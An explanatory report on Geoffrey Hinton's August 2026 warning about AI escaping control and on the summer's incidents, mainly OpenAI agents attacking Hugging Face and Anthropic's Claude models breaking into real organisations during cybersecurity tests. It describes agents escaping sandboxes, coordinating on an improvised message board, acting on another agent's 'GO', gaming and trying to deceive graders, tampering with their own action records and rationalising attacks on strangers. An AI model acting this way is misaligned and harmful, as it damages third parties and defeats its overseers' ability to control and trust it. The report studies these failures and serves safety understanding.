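# Geoffrey Hinton's August 2026 warning that more AI systems will escape control

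## What Hinton said in Las Vegas

On 5 August 2026, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, that AI systems will become harder to control as they become smarter, and that people should expect many damaging cyberattacks. In the preceding weeks, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Meta made a similar disclosure on the day Hinton spoke. The press reported the warning and the incidents as one story, which makes it harder to distinguish what Hinton said from the context reporters added.

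Hinton is a professor emeritus at the University of Toronto. He spent his career on artificial neural networks, programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. Nearly all current AI uses them. He won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for this work, and by then Confino (2024), in *Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton is both AI pioneer and front man*, was already also calling him a front man of alarm. He had worked at Google until 1 May 2023, when he announced his resignation so that he could speak more freely. The next day Fortune (2023) reported his "nightmare scenario", in which chatbots begin to seek power. Later that week he told a technology conference that he wished he had a simple solution but was not sure there was one.

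Hinton is often quoted as putting the chance that AI eventually wipes out humanity at 10% to 20%. *Godfather of AI* (Egan, 2026), CNN's report from Ai4, still gave that range in August 2026, but it linked to a CNBC story from June 2025, so the estimate predates the summer's incidents and does not take them into account. It is a personal judgement, and Egan reports no calculation behind it. Hinton was already voicing his general worry about AI in May 2026, two months before the first disclosure, in the lecture that became MIT's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2026). In October, he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*.

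### The press conference and the panel

Ai4 ran for three days at the Venetian and drew more than 12,000 people by its organiser's count (Ai4, 2026). Hinton spoke there at least twice on the Wednesday, at a press conference and on a keynote panel with the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Andrew Ng, formerly of Google Brain. Yun-Hee Kim of *The Washington Post* moderated the panel. Li and Ng both thought that fear had come to dominate public talk about AI.

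Most of the quotations come from overlapping write-ups by three reporters, who do not always say which session a remark came from. Vegas PBS's *The Future of AI* (2026), a local television programme that aired on 13 August, also included a clip of just over four minutes about the keynote.

At the press conference, Hinton told CNN that as these systems get smarter, people will see "more and more complex intentions" in them and "more and more ability to escape control". The second prediction is easier to check, because testers can measure an ability to escape, at least roughly, by putting a model in an isolated environment and seeing whether it gets out. Intentions are much harder to measure, since even the reasoning a model writes out before it acts may omit some of what drives it.

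Hinton is probably thinking of subgoals, which are steps a system adopts because they help with a goal somebody gave it. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes him in September saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if no bad actor is involved. He said present systems are mainly concerned with achieving whatever goal people give them. On this reading, a system doesn't need built-in malice to turn against people, only a goal and enough ability to work out that people are in the way of it.

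He also said that people will not keep control "in the simple way of just outthinking them so they can't escape". Egan writes that he said this "on the sidelines" of the conference, presumably at the same press conference. The claim rules out only one method of control, in which people foresee whatever a system might try and block it in advance. It leaves open other methods, including the one Hinton recommends.

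The claim is also mainly about systems smarter than people, which Hinton does not think exist yet. The Current's *AI pioneers are split on the technology’s risk to jobs* reported that when he was asked on the panel whether AI had already passed human intelligence, he said it was not yet beyond human abilities in everything. He said it might get there within "the next few to 20 years", adding "probably less". So the models in the July incidents can be at most early evidence for this claim.

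On the panel, Hinton predicted "lots of nasty cyberattacks" but immediately added that the future is very uncertain. He relied on an old argument in computer security, that defenders may have more resources but "the attacker only needs to be successful once", while the defender has to succeed every time. If each attempt independently has a one in a thousand chance of working, at least one of a thousand attempts will succeed about 63% of the time. Automated attempts that take little effort therefore favour the attacker, unless the defender learns from the failed ones or can limit the damage when one succeeds.

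Egan introduces the prediction as one about "rogue AI hackers", but Hinton's quoted words do not specify who the attackers will be. They could be criminals using AI as a tool or an AI system acting without instructions. The only research he cited on the panel is closer to the criminals' case. Buntz (2026), in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge*, reports that Hinton described a new kind of computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Hinton said that a conventional worm looks for the same security flaw everywhere, whereas this one looks around and finds a new flaw.

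He was almost certainly talking about a University of Toronto study that Fortune (2026) had covered in June. The researchers released an AI-driven worm on a simulated corporate network, and in a week it exploited nearly three-quarters of the network with no human involvement. The result is worrying as a demonstration of what people could build, but the researchers made the worm deliberately to study it, so the result is little evidence of whether a model would do this unasked.

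Hinton then said that the companies investing in AI have "a vested interest in telling you two things": that it won't go rogue, and that it won't cause mass unemployment. He probably said this on the panel, because Egan reports it together with his remark that there is a lot to worry about, which The Current and Buntz both place there. If Hinton is right about the companies' motive, the public has a reason to discount their reassurances, though that doesn't make any particular reassurance false.

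Hinton also said, according to Buntz, that all industries, including tobacco, would like to avoid regulation. He said the AI industry has spent heavily on persuading people that developing AI is the accelerator and regulation the brakes, but he would rather call regulation the steering wheel. Ng, on the same stage, thought the leading companies instead had an interest in playing up the danger so that lawmakers would restrict freely available competitors.

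Hinton's last claim was that people have to work out how to make AI systems benevolent and "make them care about us more than they care about themselves". Egan dates this remark to the Wednesday but does not name the session. Hinton had proposed a version of this idea at the same conference a year earlier. He thinks it might be feasible "because we're still in control", which implies a deadline, since according to his other claims that control will weaken as the systems improve.

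Asked what AI will be like in ten years, Hinton said "nobody really has a clue". A decade ago, few people would have expected chatbots that can answer any question and occasionally make things up. The caveat applies to his own forecasts too. In keeping with it, none of them has a date or number except the loose range for when AI will overtake people, so nobody can say how many cyberattacks would count as "lots". Later events can still show whether things are moving in the direction he described, and for the reasons he gave.

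### Which incidents he meant

Egan describes what OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed, then writes that Hinton found "the incidents" to be "somewhat scary". Hinton does not name a company or describe a particular break-in in the remarks CNN quotes.

Buntz's account is a bit more specific about what Hinton referred to. It says that during the keynote Hinton pointed to recent cases of AI systems escaping their test environments at prominent AI companies, and spoke of AIs "doing things people did not intend them to do". The next sentence names OpenAI and Anthropic, but again in the reporter's words. It seems safe to assume that Hinton had those two in mind, as everybody was discussing their cases. It is less clear that he meant Meta, because its disclosure came out on the same day and neither reporter shows that Hinton knew of it when he spoke.

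Some later coverage lost this distinction. Dunya News' *AI 'Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns advanced AI could become harder to control* (2026), which carries a Toronto dateline although he spoke in Las Vegas, says Hinton himself referred to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It looks like a rewrite of the CNN story that attributes the background to him.

These were the disclosures up to and including that day. The first date comes from *AISN #78*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, and the others come from Egan's report and the CNN stories it links to.

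- **16 July:** Hugging Face, a platform where users share AI models and machine-learning tools, disclosed a break-in.
- **22 July** (the date of CNN's story): OpenAI's disclosure that its own models, under test, had carried out the attack on Hugging Face.
- **30 July:** Anthropic disclosed that models of its own had broken into outside systems during tests.
- **4 August:** Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed that Anthropic's most advanced model had used fake identities to deceive real people and had tried to plant malicious code.
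- **5 August:** Meta disclosed that one of its AI agents had hacked into another organisation's systems.

On the same Wednesday, OpenAI researchers gave a talk about the Hugging Face investigation at Black Hat USA, a security conference, according to the Center for AI Safety's next issue. Hinton therefore spoke before much of the detail was public and before several further incidents came to light.

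### What the companies were testing

An AI agent is an AI model set up to take actions on a computer over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot only answers questions. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it and returns the result as new input, and the model writes the next command. This loop can run for hours without anyone reading the output. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep their actions from affecting the outside world.

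Several of the summer's incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, which test how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. A common format is the capture-the-flag exercise, which comes from hacking contests between people. The organisers hide a piece of text, the flag, on a target machine, and the contestant has to break in and find it. The format is popular because it is easy to score, since the submitted text either matches the flag or doesn't. The drawback is that a correct flag doesn't show how the model got it, so an unintended route gets the same score as the intended one.

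Testers often run these evaluations with the model's usual safeguards off. Safeguards are the filters and monitoring that a company adds to a released model to block harmful use, separate from what the model learned in training to do or refuse. If a filter blocked the first hacking command, the test would measure the filter rather than what the model can do. The company wants to know what the model could do at its most capable, because someone might steal it or find a way around the filters. Without knowing that, the company would find it hard to decide how strong the safeguards need to be.

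This is a reasonable way to run a test, but it gives a capable model instructions to hack something while one of the normal layers of protection is missing. Safety then depends heavily on the sandbox and the people who set it up. If they misconfigure it, the test may be connected to the internet, and commands meant for a practice target can reach somebody's real machine.

"Going rogue" is a poor description of that. In the remarks CNN quotes, Hinton used the phrase only for what companies say will not happen. Two days later, Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, asked whether it was time to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. "Containment failure" is a more neutral term for any case in which a model's actions reach systems outside the test, whoever or whatever caused it. Misalignment, by contrast, is behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers or users intend.

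Containment can fail without misalignment, for instance when a model attacks an address its testers gave it and cannot tell that the address belongs to a stranger. Hinton's argument at the press conference was about what AI systems will try to do, so such a case supports it only weakly. The support is much stronger when a model has good evidence that it is attacking a real company and continues anyway.

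## OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had good evidence that it was a real company with no part in their test. Many of them noted this in their reasoning and continued anyway. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the same day, after six days at OpenAI's offices. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

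Both accounts rely heavily on the agents' written reasoning, known as the chain of thought. A statement that an agent "believed" something means only that the belief appeared in its chain of thought.

### Messages between sandboxes

The trouble began in training, two months before the attack. OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes, many of them without internet access, but let them install software from a shared internal package server. On 8 May, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent received a spreadsheet task that required files stored on Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, so the task was impossible, which OpenAI had not intended. The agent tried to get out through the package server and failed, but left a file there in the process.

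Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database file. It reasoned that another agent might have it and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and started leaving their own. The agents had legitimate access to the server, so leaving notes took no hacking. By 26 May, agents had also used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

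Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access it should not have had, but training continued. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat conference, that the company started training a new "highly persistent" model on 11 June. That model, which later drove the attack on Hugging Face, trained while the message board and the route to the internet were both available.

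On 26 June, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The responders traced the activity to the evaluation and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. By 4 July the agents were producing so much traffic that the server went down. OpenAI's security team found the break-in on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board.

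According to the technical report, cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Wijk and colleagues date the start of the runs behind the attack to 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. This is plausible, but its own report shows that on-call responders had recognised a message board more than a week earlier. So at least some people at OpenAI knew the most important facts, that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, but the tests restarted anyway. It probably didn't help that the crisis took the form of an outage, which a company can repair without asking what the agents were doing.

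### The attack

On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board on the rebuilt server. More than 50 agents found it within a few hours. One of them wrote in its chain of thought: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Wijk and colleagues estimate that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board by the end of 13 July and had sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

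The agents escaped their isolation by exploiting previously unknown software flaws. On 9 July, one agent searching for solutions online broke into a customer's application hosted by Modal, a cloud computing company. It found nothing useful there, but the agents kept the application as a base. The next day, another agent found working Hugging Face logins left exposed on the internet and shared them on the board.

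Early on 11 July, an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal private data. After a second agent reproduced the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. They were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers by that afternoon, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several of its server clusters.

Activity fell sharply on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues think this was because the agents were getting few useful results and many runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. They do not know why so many runs stopped at once. Nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed the attack, so the company did not stop it deliberately.

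Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack "by an autonomous AI agent". It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, agents had been breaking into OpenAI's own research network. On 19 July they gained administrator control of a research cluster, and their activity set off an alert. OpenAI's staff investigated and found Hugging Face logins among files that agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel the logins. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had used them. Nine days after the first break-in, the two companies realised that they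 were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

### What the agents took

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data, including parts of private datasets. They also collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging platform. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 actions over one weekend, according to SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways*.

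Some of the private material became public for a time because agents used public pages on Hugging Face to pass data to each other. In one case they encrypted the data before uploading it. In another, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied rows of a private dataset into a public one. The unreleased model did most of the damage, but the attack also involved GPT-5.6, which was already a commercial product, although the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards.

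Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or applications. SecureWorld noted that this finding rested on the company's own investigation. The agents did modify one private code repository, but the change never reached a released product. Modal said the intrusion had affected its customer's application but not its platform. OpenAI said in a July update, which Quartz (2026) covered, that its agents had accessed four accounts on four other services. It said the incident had not affected its own customers' data or products.

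The agents did less harm than administrator-level access could have allowed. They could probably have deleted or altered much of what they reached, but had little reason to because they were trying to pass a test. Hugging Face's and OpenAI's defences deserve little credit for limiting the harm.

### Why a test led to an attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. Each task points the agent to a vulnerability in a piece of software, and the agent has to turn it into a working attack and retrieve a flag as proof. Some vulnerabilities can't be turned into an attack, and it is not always easy to tell which, so ExploitGym accidentally included some impossible tasks.

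Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by an OpenAI model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. On average, an unsolved task came up more than 40 times as often as one that had been solved. Some of the 198 may just be very hard, but this is strong evidence that agents looked for workarounds when they could not do what OpenAI had asked.

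Scoring well on a task in a way its designers did not intend is known as reward hacking. It comes from how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The grader can only reward what it measures. OpenAI's standard example is an agent in a boat-racing game that kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course, because the targets earned points.

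OpenAI found more worrying examples in the training of the models behind the attack. It had asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Its chain of thought included the question "but allowed?" and then "We just need solve. Fine." Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the page did not let it set one. It took administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and was also rewarded in training.

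Attempts to probe the test environment in this way became more common during one training run that contributed to the model. OpenAI says only that the rewards "may have contributed" to what the model did later. That seems too cautious, because this kind of training is meant to make rewarded behaviour more common. It is harder to say how much of the July attack these rewards explain.

OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent, which helps with long, solvable tasks but makes an agent keep going on an impossible one after it runs out of legitimate options. Agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they reasoned, and OpenAI gave some of them far more room to reason than its products allow. The agents rarely gave up, though a person in the same position might have reported that the task was broken. OpenAI now says that its training should reward models for stopping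 safely or asking for clarification.

The message board was the main reason hundreds of agents with different tasks ended up in one attack, which reward hacking and persistence do not explain. OpenAI trains some models to split work among several agents through an official tool, and thinks the improvised messages grew out of this training. Agents on the board divided up the work, gave each other assignments and took on each other's goals. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 had received assignments that traced back to that agent.

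Some agents worked against their own scores. Recruiters on the board looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks but teach the others something about the scorer. OpenAI also found agents that had stopped reasoning about their own task and collected access and credentials because these might help the group. This is fairly close to the subgoals Hinton has in mind. OpenAI set the goal of passing a test, and agents derived a goal of gaining access to other people's computers from it. Neither account describes a goal of harming people.

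In OpenAI's clearest example of a goal passing between agents, one agent planned to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused after reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A second agent then posted GO on the board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, apparently without checking whether the second had authority to approve anything, which it did not.

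### Answers or the scorer

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any ExploitGym task. They could have submitted those flags on 8 or 9 July, before the attack on Hugging Face. They held back because they had concluded from the paper describing the test, which according to Willison (2026) appeared on 11 May, that the scorer would also read the record of their actions and reject any flag they had not obtained through the intended vulnerability.

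OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check. The agents could have cheated successfully with the flags they already had, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI and the outside investigators disagree somewhat about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal this. They trace the attack to larger projects on the board to fool or tamper with the scorer.

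The second explanation fits the main attack better. The agents already had a way to produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution to steal. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that many agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag, because of what they believed about the grader. OpenAI's explanation fits the early stages better, such as the search that led an agent to Modal. The two explanations therefore differ mostly in emphasis.

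The right fix depends on whether the agents were only looking up answers or also trying to deceive the scorer. If they were only looking up answers, developers could do a lot by hiding the answers and removing broken tasks. Agents that try to deceive a scorer interfere with a method people use to find out what a model can do. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticised the company for treating the problem as mostly ordinary. Mowshowitz also complained that the technical report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning, although the shorter summary quotes some.

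At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. In roughly 7% of the records, agents had tampered with parts of the record, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both accounts could be true if those logs differ from the records the investigators received, but neither establishes whether they do.

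OpenAI agrees with Wijk and colleagues that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent's written reasoning gave deceiving humans as the motive, and OpenAI found little evidence that agents tried to thwart human reviewers. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' aims, but their ability to alter records is less reassuring, because an altered record can mislead a person as easily as a program.

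### Whether the agents knew

The agents' reasoning leaves little doubt that many recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote that they were attacking an outside company with a leaked credential, which was "arguably unauthorized", then added "Yet goal solution." Wijk and colleagues conclude that agents joined even though they saw the attack as unethical and outside their task. The reasons they gave were that the board's research into cheating would be useful to many agents and that they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

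Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace quickly joined it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only about 1,200 ever used the board, and most of those had impossible tasks and had already looked for a way to cheat. The 90% figure therefore shows how readily such agents joined an attack already under way, not how often agents would start one.

Some agents refused to take part. One read about the break-ins on the board, called them "clearly unethical" and wrote "We won't." Others rejected a proposal to email a dataset's owner under false pretences, or at least objected to doing so without the group's consent, and a few took destructive action to stop a transfer of private data. The model could evidently recognise the problem and sometimes act on it. But the agents shared their discoveries, so the refusals did little to stop the attack while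 enough others continued.

Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long records to go through and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, so their exact percentages could be off. They are much less likely to be wrong about the general pattern, since OpenAI's separate review also found agents that noted the attack was out of scope and continued.

### Later disclosures

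OpenAI continued to search its records for similar behaviour and found more cases. On 16 September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out how the company would disclose such cases and added six reports from the previous six months. Later that month, Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) reported the company's disclosure that agents had interacted with several of those sites in unexpected ways.

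The first known case involving user data became public on 25 September. *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites, at unlisted links. The images came from users who had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data. OpenAI had got most, but not all, of the images removed by then.

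*OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) pointed out that it is unclear whether the leak had anything to do with Hugging Face. If it did, OpenAI would have to correct its August statement that the incident had not affected customer data. Oreskovic also described research by the startup Parse, first reported by *The New York Times*, which found that OpenAI's agents had created nearly a million shortened web links in July. The links contained encoded fragments of computer programs.

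OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations of "misaligned agent activity" by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). OpenAI was also notifying organisations whose websites its agents had only used in unintended ways, so the total is not a count of break-ins. The company still described Hugging Face as the most severe case it had found.

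The later cases changed OpenAI's explanation of the attack. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page OpenAI updates as it investigates, says the company first understood the attack mainly as a security issue. OpenAI now attributes it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". This explanation fits the evidence better. Security flaws explain how the agents got out, but not why they were trying to, or why similar behaviour had appeared in training since May.

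### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all training and use of the unreleased model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August it was slowly resuming some of its research, but its largest planned training run remained on hold.

OpenAI is putting more layers of isolation between its agents and the internet, so that one flaw should no longer be enough to let them out. It also requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. OpenAI already had such monitors but was not running them on the July tests. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they should pause the activity.

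OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but the company improved those monitors after the incident with the July behaviour in mind, so new behaviour could be harder to recognise. Detection was also only part of the problem, because OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in May and again in June, and the runs continued. The new rules on who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run may matter as much as the monitors.

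In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym can fall by more than 99% when they run with the instructions and controls of its coding product. This suggests that the behaviour depends heavily on how people set up the agent. The reduction might still not be enough for a test with tens of thousands of agents, since a single agent started the message board in July.

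OpenAI is also changing its training so that graders assess both whether and how a model completed a task, and reward it for recognising a broken task or stopping safely. It is building exercises that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long tasks.

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It says that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now work around technical controls, cooperate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that no human directed. It expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon.

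## Anthropic's models and the organisations they broke into

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to look for similar cases in its own records. It began on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, after finding runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases, found among 141,006 runs, in which Claude broke into the systems of three organisations, one of them as early as April. Anthropic managed to reach two of the organisations before it published, and neither had noticed the break-in.

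The break-ins all happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, a contractor also involved in Meta's incident. Anthropic told Claude in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between the two companies had led to a misconfiguration that left the exercise machines online, and neither company knew. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag. The models ran without the usual safeguards but still had their ordinary safety training.

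Unlike OpenAI's agents, Claude therefore didn't have to break out of anything, which makes the escape itself much less worrying. What Claude did when it came across real systems is more important evidence.

### What each model did

On 9 September Anthropic published a longer account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added a fourth case and much more detail on the other three.

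Claude Opus 4.7's task was to break into a fictional company's chat application and find a user's name. After failing for most of its session, it found a real company on the internet with almost the same name and attacked that instead. This happened in four runs of the exercise. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, it downloaded all the users' email addresses, retrieved chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the company's system no longer responded.

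In all four runs, Opus 4.7 recognised in its chain of thought that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic said in July that this case had the most serious effects of the three.

Claude Mythos 5 put many more people's computers at risk by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry programmers use to install most Python software. The package was meant to be installed by the fictional company's machines. The model spent most of the session getting a PyPI account, and at one stage it was looking for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed and run it.

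Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms, which install new packages in isolation to check them for malware. One firm's scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database. The outcome could easily have been worse, since anybody could have installed the package while it was online. The model was preparing another package when its session ran out.

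The third case involved an internal research model that Anthropic expects is about as capable as Mythos 5. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, and while searching for the machine, the model found the internet. It spent about 50,000 tokens (fragments of words) testing and reasoning about whether the internet was real, and concluded that it was a sealed replica. It then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. It broke into one company's system, downloaded files and installed a script to control the machine remotely. Later it noticed a real company's name, declared the system out of scope and stopped.

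An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible for the fourth case, which happened in January 2026, before the others. Anthropic's July search had missed it, and the company found it in August while collecting transcripts for outside investigators. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to abort, but a misconfiguration stopped the abort command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, but between attempts it gained administrator access to a stranger's machine, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's private information.

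### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) Claude had instructions to attack something and had been wrongly told it was offline, so it concluded, "arguably reasonably" in Anthropic's view, that the real systems it met were simulated. Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

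This explanation depends on what Claude believed. In the July account, the evidence for that belief was what Claude had written in its chain of thought. On 10 August, 22 members of the US House of Representatives challenged Anthropic on this point in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). They cited the company's earlier research, which had found that a model's written reasoning often omits the factors that drive its behaviour, and asked whether Anthropic had tested the stated belief in any other way, such as by rerunning the models with something changed.

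Anthropic replied on 24 August. Casar (2026), the congressman who had led the letter, called the reply "insufficient". The reply mentioned follow-up experiments but did not include their results, and Anthropic had still not released the logs.

Anthropic's position had already begun to shift by 31 August, when *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents both to poor operational security and to two problems with the models. The September account examined those problems in detail. One is what Anthropic calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. The other is recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that it had inferred Claude's beliefs too confidently from the model's statements alone, and said it had been in a hurry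 to disclose.

The September explanation is better, but the July one isn't entirely wrong. The misconfiguration explains how Claude reached strangers' computers, and Anthropic still thinks that properly isolated tests would have prevented all four incidents. But the misconfiguration doesn't explain why Claude kept going when the evidence suggested the victims were real.

The July account contained some of the evidence for biased reasoning. Early in its run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that if this were the real internet, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. That was the correct year, but Mythos 5 took it as a sign that somebody had staged the environment.

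### Whether Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation

Anthropic tested this most directly by resampling, which means rerunning a model many times from a chosen point in a recorded episode, often with one fact changed. If Mythos 5 attacked because it mistook the internet for a simulation, evidence that the internet was real should make it attack less.

Anthropic reran the model from two points in the Mythos 5 record. The first was when the model was still exploring what it could reach and had done no harm, and the second was when it was about to commit to publishing the package. In some reruns, Anthropic's researchers edited what the model had just seen to look more like a real system, and in others more like a fake one. They then let the model continue for five turns. An AI grader recorded what the model wrote about its surroundings and whether it kept acting against systems outside its sandbox.

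The edits had a large effect on what the model wrote but little effect on its behaviour. At the later point, in about 11% of unedited reruns and 88% of reruns with the more realistic evidence, the model noted that the target might be real. It acted outside the sandbox in roughly 45% of reruns, whichever evidence it saw. At the earlier point it did so in between 74% and 89% of reruns, again with no clear effect from the evidence. In one rerun the model wrote that the registry looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

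A more explicit edit did work. The researchers added a line stating that the machine was on the public internet and was not a replica. After that, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

So Mythos 5 was not indifferent to whether its victims were real, or the blunt statement would have made little difference. It seems to have needed near-certainty that they were real before it would stop. It may have sincerely believed that the internet was probably simulated, because a model can note that a target may be real and still think it unlikely. But even if the belief was sincere, publishing malware while acknowledging that it might hit strangers is reckless. In a follow-up question, the researchers asked the model how likely its target was to be real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going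 ahead anyway, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2% and did not change its plan.

Another experiment suggests that the model kept going partly because it had already started. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% when three of its own turns came after the reminder. This complicates the other results too, since each rerun began partway through an attack and the model may have just been continuing it.

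Anthropic found other evidence of bias when it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident without the preceding context. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, whereas the model had clearly labelled its surroundings as real in about 1% of its actions during the incident. This comparison probably overstates the bias, because the fresh copies hadn't seen the prompt, and a model told that it is in a simulation has a legitimate reason to read ambiguous clues that way. Still, the prompt alone can't easily explain a gap that large.

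The timing of the model's admissions is also suspicious. Anthropic paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it had settled on its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. By the time it published the package, it hardly ever did, even though it had seen more of the real internet. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often (27% against 13%) when the question came as a private note that its operators would not read.

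Anthropic also examined the model with tools that translate its internal activity into words. They picked up signs of "this is real" in 19% of the actions in which the model was writing about a simulation. The tools can produce false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence. Neither this result nor the resampling proves that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems, but they give good reason to question its statements about the simulation, which the July account had taken at face value.

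### Authorisation and the lucky stop

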